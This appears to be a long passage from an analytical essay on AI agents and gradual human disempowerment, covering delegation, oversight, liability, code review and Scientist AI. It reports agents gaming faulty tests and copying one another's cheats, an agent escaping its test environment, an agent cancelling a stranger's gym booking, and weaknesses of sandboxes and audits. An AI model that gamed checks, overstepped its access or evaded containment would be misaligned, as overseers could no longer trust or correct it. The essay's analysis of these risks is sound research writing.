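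A critic pointed out that machines became stronger than humans long ago, yet humans kept control of the future. Christiano replied that physical power is about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may be much more useful for goals that are easy to measure than for those that aren't. This reply works only if AI remains worse at pursuing goals that are hard to measure. Christiano accepts that a system might learn from short tasks what people want and apply it correctly to long ones.

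### Collapse without a takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, whereas an accumulative one starts with many systems that each damage a few sectors, and damage in one sector makes the others more fragile.

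Her example is set in 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given criminals thousands of ways into important networks. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official instructions, and governments that might have helped one another are dealing with riots at home.

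Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that damage can spread quickly, but not her claim that it could be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

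### Why institutions serve people

Human influence could also disappear during an economic boom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

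A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. The need for educated workers and motivated armies gave many states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. If agents and machines did this work, the government could offend most of its citizens without losing much. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

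The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and pensioners in many countries have a great deal of political influence without working. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their influence isn't evidence of what would happen if a state needed no one's work.

The same reasoning applies to the economy and to culture. Most people's power as consumers comes from wages, and companies that no longer paid wages would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Harmful ideas have usually stopped spreading when they ruined the communities that held them, but agents could keep spreading an idea however badly its human followers fared.

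A problem in one area can also make another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That solves the immediate problem, but citizens who used to support the state through their taxes would depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have less and less say in decisions, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

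Every agent in this account could do exactly what its principal asked. Firms and governments would still replace people with agents because doing so benefited them, and those that refused would fall behind.

### From purchasing to management

Suppose a large furniture manufacturer lets an AI agent buy its boards, hinges and screws. The agent compares every supplier every day, and costs fall by 4%. At first an employee approves the bigger orders. Then the suppliers start using AI sales agents that offer discounts lasting only minutes, and the company misses several because she can't approve the orders in time. The company lets the agent place larger orders without her approval, and a year later it stops requiring her approval for any order.

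The purchasing agent now makes 4,000 small contracts a week, and the company's lawyers can read only 40 of them, so the company gives contract review to a second agent. Agents on both sides can read a hundred pages in seconds, so the contracts get longer and harder for people to follow.

By this time, managers work mainly from summaries that agents have written. The managers' approval takes a day and rarely changes the result. The board therefore lets a management agent choose suppliers, set production and hire staff within a budget, though the directors keep all their legal powers.

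The company has saved money at every step and done nothing reckless. But suppose a director now suspects that the company depends too heavily on one supplier. The employee who knew the suppliers has left, and the lawyers have not negotiated a contract for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people at the end of a long chain of delegation may keep authority in name only, and suggests deliberately making review take more effort so that they have to think.

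The director does not need to read every contract. If one in a thousand contains the same bad clause, lawyers who read a random 40 of the 4,000 contracts each week have about an 88% chance of coming across it within a year. Sampling can therefore catch repeated errors if the lawyers can still recognise them. It works less well when each contract is reasonable but together they leave the company dependent on a single factory.

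Reversing the change is harder than finding the fault. The company would have to rebuild its purchasing department and pay 4% more than its rivals, and some suppliers might no longer employ anyone who could take a call. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) extends such a chain to the whole economy. In its scenario, automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they all work quickly, and they eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside it. Auditors can't follow what it does because there are few records a person can read. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared the result to having delegated work to 100 billion employees. Almost everyone doing any work in the world would then oppose taking it back, and together they could prevent it.

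### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in such a company would read one another's work, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, preregistering the designs and predictions.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests could be passed only with a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, but it cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer in order to pass.

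Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated even in the first round, when the file was empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

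Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better, but mainly if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

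Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, he planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

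The cheating did not always spread. On the networks' second problem, every agent followed the rule. Susceptibility also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Institutions that test agents one at a time can miss what the agents do together. If one order at the furniture company went through without a safety certificate, other agents might learn from the shared records to omit the certificate. The experiments do not show agents displacing people, because no agent gained authority over anyone and a person could have removed the reason to cheat by correcting the test. The agents copied one another without making a joint plan, unlike those that coordinated in the Hugging Face intrusion.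 Vaid's results support Christiano's worry about flawed measures more than they support the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would operate even among agents that never cheated.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it is hard to see how owners would lose control if their agents obey them. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. They can have AI invest their money and warn them of threats to their position. A few owners and officials would then likely hold nearly all the power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

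Defenders of the view reply that owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Agents that run a ministry might likewise serve the ministry's interests while the minister signs whatever they prepare. Ownership also depends on courts and police, which could come to rely on agents.

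The royal example also supports the other side, because English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a war over it and was executed, and James II was deposed. Modern owners would have at least as much reason to resist, and they would have better advice. Some might still knowingly accept the loss in return for several decades of wealth before their agents took over, and competition would then push others to do the same.

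Davidson's own strongest argument for the view assumes AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs sell agents that flatter users and play down long-term risks, because customers prefer them. People come to believe whatever justifies relying on these agents, and those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts it would last, since people could have millions of AI systems work on correcting the remaining misalignment. He thinks this effort would fail mainly if those systems were sabotaging it.

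Most people would lose their influence whether it went to agents or to a handful of owners, but the remedies differ. Taxes and wider ownership could spread power among people, but they would not help much if owners no longer controlled their agents.

### Could voters and regulators reverse course?

A step that benefits any one firm can harm every firm if they all take it, which is the usual reason for regulation. Suppose 100 firms can each save $1 million a year by dropping human review, and each firm that does so adds $5 million a year in expected losses, spread evenly over all 100. A firm that drops review saves $1 million and bears only $50,000 of the losses it adds. But if all of them drop it, each is $4 million a year worse off, so a law requiring review would benefit every firm.

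In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that stories of gradual decline leave out this kind of response. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that would slow or reverse it. People form movements, fight over new technology and sometimes refuse it. They may react to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur, so events could change course or reverse several times. Davidson adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and that only a few states and companies would have to agree.

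One answer is that a country that slows down will fall behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments require human oversight of major business decisions. Automated industries then leave or stop trading with the strictest countries, and voters blame politicians for the lost jobs. The scenario gives no evidence of how likely these events are. Countries maintain expensive rules on pollution and working conditions despite foreign competition, though they often weaken them under pressure.

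A better answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that people could lose their means of resistance along with their work. Strikes have little effect on a firm without workers, and protests have less effect when the police force is automated. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect such measures mostly to delay the problem. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

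If they are right, the ease of reversal depends on when people try it. The furniture company could restore human approval in a week during the first year, but might need several years once its whole industry had automated. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on agents does not by itself meet that condition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

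### How capable would the agents have to be?

The early steps do not require agents that are better than people. Suppose a human buyer does work worth $120,000 a year and costs $90,000, for a net gain of $30,000. An agent that does work worth half as much but costs $5,000 yields a net gain of $55,000, so the company makes more money with the worse buyer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, rather than agents working alone. If those teams win business while the AI distorts their members' judgement, important work could drift away from human values before fully autonomous agents take it over.

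The last steps require much more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually do nearly all cognitive work better or more cheaply than people. Current agents are not close to that, and they fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. As long as a government needs human technicians, soldiers and taxpayers, those people can bargain with it. An irreversible loss of influence therefore seems to require at least AGI, along with machines that can do much of the physical work. Christiano goes further and describes his 100 billion employees as a collective far more powerful than humanity. In his version, people end up facing superhuman ability spread across many systems that they chose to deploy one at a time.

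## The view that agents are ordinary technology and need ordinary safeguards

Some people doubt that competition will force firms to hand over control as the furniture manufacturer did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to predictions, whether hopeful or gloomy, that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They also think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. To deal with catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

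On this view, long tasks present a familiar problem. A builder may spend a year on a house whose owner lives abroad. The owner pays in stages, has a surveyor inspect the foundations before the walls go up, and holds back the last payment until the roof is on. The owner can do all this without knowing the builder's ultimate goals. The traveller going to Lisbon could treat her booking agent similarly. A prepaid card would cap its spending at 900 euros, and a separate email address would keep it out of her correspondence.

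### How fast people will adopt agents

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the making of products and from their adoption, and argue that each moves at its own pace. A laboratory may train a better model in months, but a hospital still has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide whether to trust a product built on it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect adoption to lag decades behind technical ability. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model doesn't reveal whether a product is useful, which fits Epoch AI's experience with models that lead the benchmarks but fall short at office work. In a later post, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will bring sudden effects. If they are right, people will see agents fail at minor jobs before trusting them with important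 ones.

The evidence on how fast agents are being adopted is mixed. A study by the software company ServiceNow, reported by the Financial Express, found that 54% of enterprises in India were deploying agents but only 11% had adopted autonomous workflows. Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions, but only for a limited list of drugs. Adoption in software has been much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where the share of code changes attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% within roughly a year. More than 10 million people set up Meta's personal agent in six weeks. An estimate of decades may still be right for hospitals and power grids, but it was wrong for programming.

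### Supervising agents as firms supervise people

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied this outlook to agents in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. He was responding to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to competitors that did. Lee thinks they overlooked a third option, since people have always delegated work to others who might put their own interests first, and have found ways of supervising them that work well enough.

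When Lee tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it asked permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand the requests, and they soon annoyed him, so he began giving blanket permission for common commands. He concluded that limiting an agent's access is a better way to supervise it than approving every step. Claude Code could reach only the folder it was working in, so he could let it edit files there without much worry.

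Under the principle of least privilege in security engineering, a person or program gets only the access that the job requires. Firms can't apply this very strictly to employees, whose work varies from day to day. But a firm can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, confine it to a sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer) that holds only the necessary data, and delete the copy afterwards. The user then has to judge the finished work but not each step.

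An agent's finished work still has to leave the sandbox before it reaches users. Many software companies run automatic tests on every change, have an experienced developer read it, release it to perhaps 1% of users first, and keep a record so that they can undo it. A fault that would have reached a million customers then reaches ten thousand. Lee sees the same order of proposal, review and execution in factory construction, legal motions and clinical research. Building a factory takes months or years, so the owner loses little by spending a week reviewing plans that an agent drew up in five minutes. The people who approve such plans seldom hurry, because they risk losing their jobs if they approve a bad one but not if they ask for more documents.

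This works less well for the furniture company, whose suppliers offered discounts that lasted only minutes. A reader of Lee's essay raised a harder case, a bodyguard who has to wait for approval before acting. Lee conceded that armies will let machines make some split-second decisions and that this will have bad consequences, but he expects people to keep deciding how many machines to send and where. By the same reasoning, the furniture company could give its purchasing agent a weekly budget and a list of approved suppliers, and let it take any discounts within those limits. The company would still need someone who understood the business well enough to set them.

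### How far an AI agent resembles an employee

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal–agent problem. The agent, who does the work, knows more about it than the principal, who delegates it, and may want something different. A shop owner who can't watch the shop's buyer all day can't tell whether a bad deal came from poor luck, laziness or a bribe. The owner can offer the buyer a share of the profits, check the work more often, or limit what the buyer can decide.

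Profit-sharing doesn't work on software. An AI agent doesn't take bribes or skip work, so it lacks many of the usual reasons for cheating an employer. But employers know roughly what people want and can bargain with them, whereas an AI agent's aims come from training and may surprise its developer. The developer can train a new version with different rewards, while a customer who rents the agent can only change its instructions or its access.

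Employers can, in principle, learn more about an AI agent than about a human employee. They can record its every action, put the same model through the same situation a hundred times with small changes, and test it for months before giving it real work. But testing can't easily show whether good behaviour will last. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* names one version of this difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well, and another after King Lear, because it's hard to know how someone will treat you once they have power over you. Employers face both problems with people too, but an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested for exactly this, which job candidates rarely do.

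Copying AI agents cuts costs, makes least privilege easier to apply, and lets a correction to the model reach every copy at once. But copying also removes a protection that firms get automatically from the differences between people. If two human reviewers each miss 10% of errors, independently of each other, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, 10% get through. A firm that has one AI agent check another should therefore want two that fail in different ways.

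The comparison between agents and employees fails most clearly on punishment. Suppose a clerk could take a $2,000 kickback on a purchase. The firm audits 5% of purchases, and a clerk who gets caught loses a job and a reputation together worth $60,000. The expected penalty is $3,000, so the kickback isn't worth taking, and the audits prevent nearly all such fraud. But audits don't deter an agent that has no job or reputation to lose, so they only catch 5% of its bad purchases.

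The speed of agents makes up for part of this. If an agent repeats the same fault in every purchase, the same audit has a 95% chance of catching it within about 60 purchases. An agent that signs thousands of contracts a week would reach that number in hours, and the firm could then correct every copy of the agent. Random audits offer very little protection against a single disastrous transfer, which the firm has to block in advance with a spending limit or a required signature.

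Society also lacks the deterrent. After an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) said that the same acts by a person could have counted as a series of white-collar felonies, but that people were largely treating them as a mishap to learn from.

### Who answers for what an agent does

An agent cancelled a stranger's place at a Melbourne gym after its user, Andrew Bird, asked whether he could move up a waiting list. According to IBTimes UK, three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code cover conduct of this kind. Unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised modification of it, carries up to two years in prison, and unauthorised modification that impairs data carries up to ten. For each offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person knew the access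 or change was unauthorised. Bird may not have known how the agent would move him up the list until it told him. Nobody has reported any charges.

If a human assistant had done the same thing, the police could have asked what the assistant knew. A court can also generally make an employer pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. That rule applies to people, so someone suing Bird would need another ground, such as carelessness in how he set up the program. The difference between a human assistant and an agent is smaller when a user repeats the request after learning what the agent did, because that user could hardly claim ignorance.

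The Institute for Law & AI recommends closing the gap by making sure that a person or company is liable when a model acts without human oversight. Who that should be is less obvious, because the user chose to run the agent, the developer trained the model, and the gym's supplier sold software that let anyone cancel anyone's booking. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue the developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that businesses deploying an AI system could be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it, but could otherwise ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent.

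The SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal in the US Congress, goes further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In an American version of the gym case, the person who lost the place might have a claim against the developer, whatever the user knew. The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so its sponsors evidently don't think liability is enough.

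The bill is a long way from being law. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as a set of minimum standards that states may exceed. The bill was still a discussion draft on December 4, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the law firm Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain because a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

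Liability suits the idea of AI as normal technology because it gives companies a reason to be careful even when nobody can foresee every way an agent might fail. Treating AI as normal still leaves room for regulation, and a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on the harms AI does today. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk and is much more alarmed than they are, also turns to this ordinary legal tool. It has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, so that injured people would not have to prove carelessness.

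Liability works best for medium-sized harms. Few people will sue over a loss as small as a place in a Pilates class. For very large harms, suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it reason to spend only a hundredth of what the risk would justify on prevention. Insurance can make up some of the difference, and insurers can require access limits and logs before selling a policy. But insurers depend on losses being mostly independent, and one fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

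### Whether human review can keep up

Lee expected agents to take over routine programming and leave people more time to review the results, which would raise productivity and make releases more rigorous. The company that He and colleagues studied is a good place to check this prediction. It sells business software and does not cap its spending on AI tools. In June 2025 it told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

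The average active developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. In the study's main estimate, AI accounts for a gain of only about 46%, and some of its other methods give smaller effects. The changes also got bigger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times.

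The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people commented on perhaps two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved twice as many without comment.

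The evidence on quality favours Lee. If careless review had let through a lot of bad code, developers would have undone more of it, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer and left slightly more comments, which suggests they weren't approving the changes without checking them.

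He and his colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The firm was also close to an ideal case for AI, and mistakes in its product can usually be undone. A hospital pharmacy that let the share of decisions with human review fall from 89% to 68% could not count on undoing its mistakes.

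Other evidence from programming is similar on volume but less clear on the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors running fleets of agents, but it had been only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before they had agents to run.

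Firms can have AI do the reviewing, but that seems to relieve people less than one might hope. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume. Of the developers surveyed, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, which adds to what they have to review.

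An article on the legal site Mondaq goes further and argues that a human in the loop is no longer possible for the most complex and consequential agents, because they work too fast and deal with too many other systems for anyone to follow. Its author wants machines to monitor the agents and turn what they find into warnings that people can act on, as safety systems in factories do, and thinks the necessary tools are at least a year away. Lee's position is similar, since he also gave up on step-by-step approval, but the two disagree about whether firms will wait for the tools. Ramgopal Rao, an Indian university head whom the Financial Express interviewed, asks whether people have enough information and time to step in, which is a more useful test than whether a human is present.

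### When the safeguards fail

Many organisations lack ordinary safeguards. In the ServiceNow study, only 22% of enterprises had processes for testing, auditing and assessing the risks of their agents. India's cybersecurity agency disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had got into Indian organisations' live systems, helped by exposed passwords or keys and by cloud accounts with too many permissions. None of the organisations had noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call these ordinary lapses with known remedies. A proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards institute write guidelines for tracking agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

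The harder failures are those in which the agent gets past a safeguard that was in place. Several readers told Lee that a sandbox holds only an agent that can't break out, and that human approval protects only people the agent can't persuade. Lee answered that he doesn't share their intuition about how much intelligence can achieve, and his essay ends by saying that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. The July break-out has since weakened his case, because an agent well short of superintelligence escaped an environment meant to contain it. One escape doesn't make sandboxes useless, but a firm can no longer treat the sandbox as a reason to stop watching what happens inside it.

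Lee's other reply is that people will always know things no machine has on record, such as a customer's private complaint or the part that failed at the last factory, so even a brilliant AI would make better decisions by consulting them. This gives an agent a reason to ask people what they know, but no reason to accept their veto if its aims differ from theirs.

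## Whether intelligence can be separated from agency

An AI system with no aims of its own would have no reason to resist a human veto, so it matters whether such a system can also be very capable. If high ability brings goal pursuit with it, agents and superintelligence pose the same risk at different stages, and each better booking agent is a step toward the system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If intelligence can be separated from agency, people could build superhuman systems that only answer questions, and the danger would begin with a separate decision to let them act.

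Intelligence can clearly be separated from agency in one sense, because an operator can always withhold tools from a highly intelligent model. It is much harder to say whether a system can become that intelligent without learning to pursue goals, or whether buyers would accept one that only answers questions.

### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the broadest case that intelligence can be separated from agency in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictures advanced AI as a large set of services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a contract or designing a turbine blade, with limited time and resources. Together, the services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing new services. AI would then speed up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion,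 but no system would have to rewrite itself or aim at anything beyond its current job.

A cancer programme under this approach might use one system to read the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict which of them are toxic, while doctors choose between the resulting plans. The task of the system that proposes molecules ends when it delivers them, so acquiring the hospital's money or still running next year would not help it complete that task.

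The weak point is coordination, because someone has to decide which service to call next. If a company automates that job too, the combined system pursues a goal and works out its own steps, which makes it an agent. Drexler allows that people could assemble agents from services but argues that they don't need to. He also accepts that services would bring plenty of risks of their own.

AI products have also developed differently from what Drexler pictured. Companies train one general model and sell it for thousands of jobs. A single bounded request to such a model is still a service in Drexler's sense, but the model that proposes the molecule can also explain how hospitals work and write a persuasive email. Its safety then depends on its stopping after it answers, because its knowledge isn't limited to the task.

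### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an attempt to make an answerer safe however much it knows. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give the probability that an answer is true. The system never commits to one theory. It weighs each by how short it is and how well it fits:

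weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−L) · P(data | theory)

Here L is the theory's length in bits. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Suppose two equally weighted theories explain the results of a drug trial, and one implies a 20% chance of liver damage while the other implies no risk. The system reports a 10% chance, whereas a system that used only the second theory would report that the drug was safe.

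Bengio and colleagues use several methods to keep the system from forming goals. Training compares the system's probabilities with a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens in the world after an answer can count as a reward. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a continuing plan. Each question should have exactly one correct probability, because a system that could choose among several correct answers might choose one for its effects.

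That last condition is hard to meet, partly because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, while a forecast that it will survive can reassure depositors, so either might come true. Users can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Contradictory questions are also a problem. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and when the condition is impossible, this means dividing zero by zero, so every answer is equally valid. The designers therefore want to screen out such questions.

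In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* set out a more developed version. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output might be 0.05. The training data distinguish facts from people's claims. If a company says its product is safe, the data record as fact that the company said so, not whether it is true, as *AI Safety* (2026) explains. The Predictor can then learn from human writing by explaining it, without learning to imitate the people who wrote it.

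In the newer design, the rule about rewards is called *consequence-invariance*. It forbids any training signal that depends on what an answer brings about. This includes the subtler practice of comparing several trained versions after release and keeping the one whose forecasts came true. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast Brazil's results. He could forecast a defeat and then play badly to make his forecast come true. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, but it never gets a reward for preferring one effect to another.

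### What the safety proof establishes

The 2026 paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. In simplified notation, the bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The paper groups possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million. With the same R, a C of 100 million would raise the bound to 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

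The argument that R is small depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to badly harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

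The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers the figure only to give a sense of scale. Real errors often share a cause. A Predictor that had learned one wrong thing about how suicidal people talk might misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the share of such Predictors could be much closer to 1% than to that tiny figure. The paper would count these shared errors as danger, but its example makes them look rarer than they may be.

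The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful effects, so it does not directly select for the dangerous Predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. Testers could show that a proposed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the value right. The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or any agent that people build around the Predictor. It states what would have to be true for the design to be safe, which engineers have yet to show.

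*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the design will have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and doubts that a system could predict the world without modelling itself. The newer version of the design largely avoids the second problem, because it lets the Predictor model its own influence and relies on training to give it no stake in the result. Whether training would achieve this at a very large scale is an empirical question.

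LawZero now has more resources to test whether intelligence can be separated from agency. In July, NVIDIA donated computing power for training and evaluating the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, the Canadian and German governments committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing facility in Canada. But the safety paper gives only a list of requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, not a finished algorithm, and leaves empirical tests of its assumptions for later. By the end of the year, the project had improved its theory but did not have a Predictor that matches the leading models.

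### Hard mathematics from a single prompt

Mathematics is the best place to look for evidence that very high ability doesn't require action. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that many of these results are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

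For this work, the model received a question and returned a manuscript. It had no budget, email account or week of notes. If that is enough to make progress on hundreds of problems that specialists had failed to solve, then a system needs very little of the Lisbon agent's kind of agency to do the most advanced intellectual work.

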